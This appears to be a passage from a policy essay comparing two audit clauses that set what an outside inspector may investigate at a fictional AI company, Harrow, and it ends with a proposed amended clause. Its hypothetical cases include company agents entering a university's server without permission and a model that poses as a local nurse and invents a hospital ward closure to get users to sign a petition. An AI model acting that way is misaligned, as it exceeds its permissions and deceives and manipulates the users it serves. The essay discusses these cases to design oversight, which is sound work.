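| Harrow's agents entered a university's server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harrow's risk report claims that a risk is low | Allowed only for the three listed subjects | Allowed |
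| A model gives partisan answers about tax | Refused | Allowed |
| A model deceives users to persuade them | Probably refused | Allowed |

The server is the easy case because neither version requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The inspector can investigate even if the agents only looked around. She can also ask about earlier weeks, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do.

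The closed clause is too narrow to cover all of Harrow's risk report. It lets the inspector check the evidence for a claim that the risk of a cyberattack is low, but not for a claim that few users become emotionally dependent on Harrow's model, although she may be the only outsider who could test it. The clause should cover anything Harrow has published about the safety of its models. Harrow might respond by publishing less, which is one reason to have laws that set a minimum for disclosure.

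The tax answers show where the open clause is too wide. Almost any political answer could be a "risk to society" to someone who disagrees with it. The inspector couldn't block the model, but a report accusing it of bias might push Harrow to retrain it. The closed clause prevents this and leaves the question to journalists and academics, who can put the same tax questions to the public model.

That exclusion could also block a needed investigation. Suppose an employee secretly trained the model to favour one candidate. No AI system acted without permission, so the inspector could not investigate under the closed clause. The clause also needs to cover unauthorised changes to a model, so that she can find out who made the change and how, without giving a view on the candidate.

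The request about deception is the hardest. Suppose the model tells users that it is a nurse at the local hospital, invents a plan to close the maternity ward and asks them to sign a petition. The closed clause probably bars the inspector from examining this, because a conversation may not count as a "consequential action" and the petition is political. The open clause lets her examine it, but the same wording also lets her judge the tax answers.

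Harrow and the inspector could amend the closed clause in this way:

> The inspector may also examine whether the evidence supports Harrow's other published claims about the safety of its models, whether anyone has changed a model without authorisation, and whether a model has tried to influence what users do by telling them things that its own records show to be false. She may not judge whether an opinion is right, balanced or desirable.

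Under the amended clause, she could report the false identity and the invented closure, but not the model's opinion that the hospital deserves more money. This limit comes mainly from the words "its own records". If the model's chain of thought shows that it made up the closure, the inspector can report that without taking a side in local politics. If the model leaves no such trace, or has repeated a false rumour, she could not report it.
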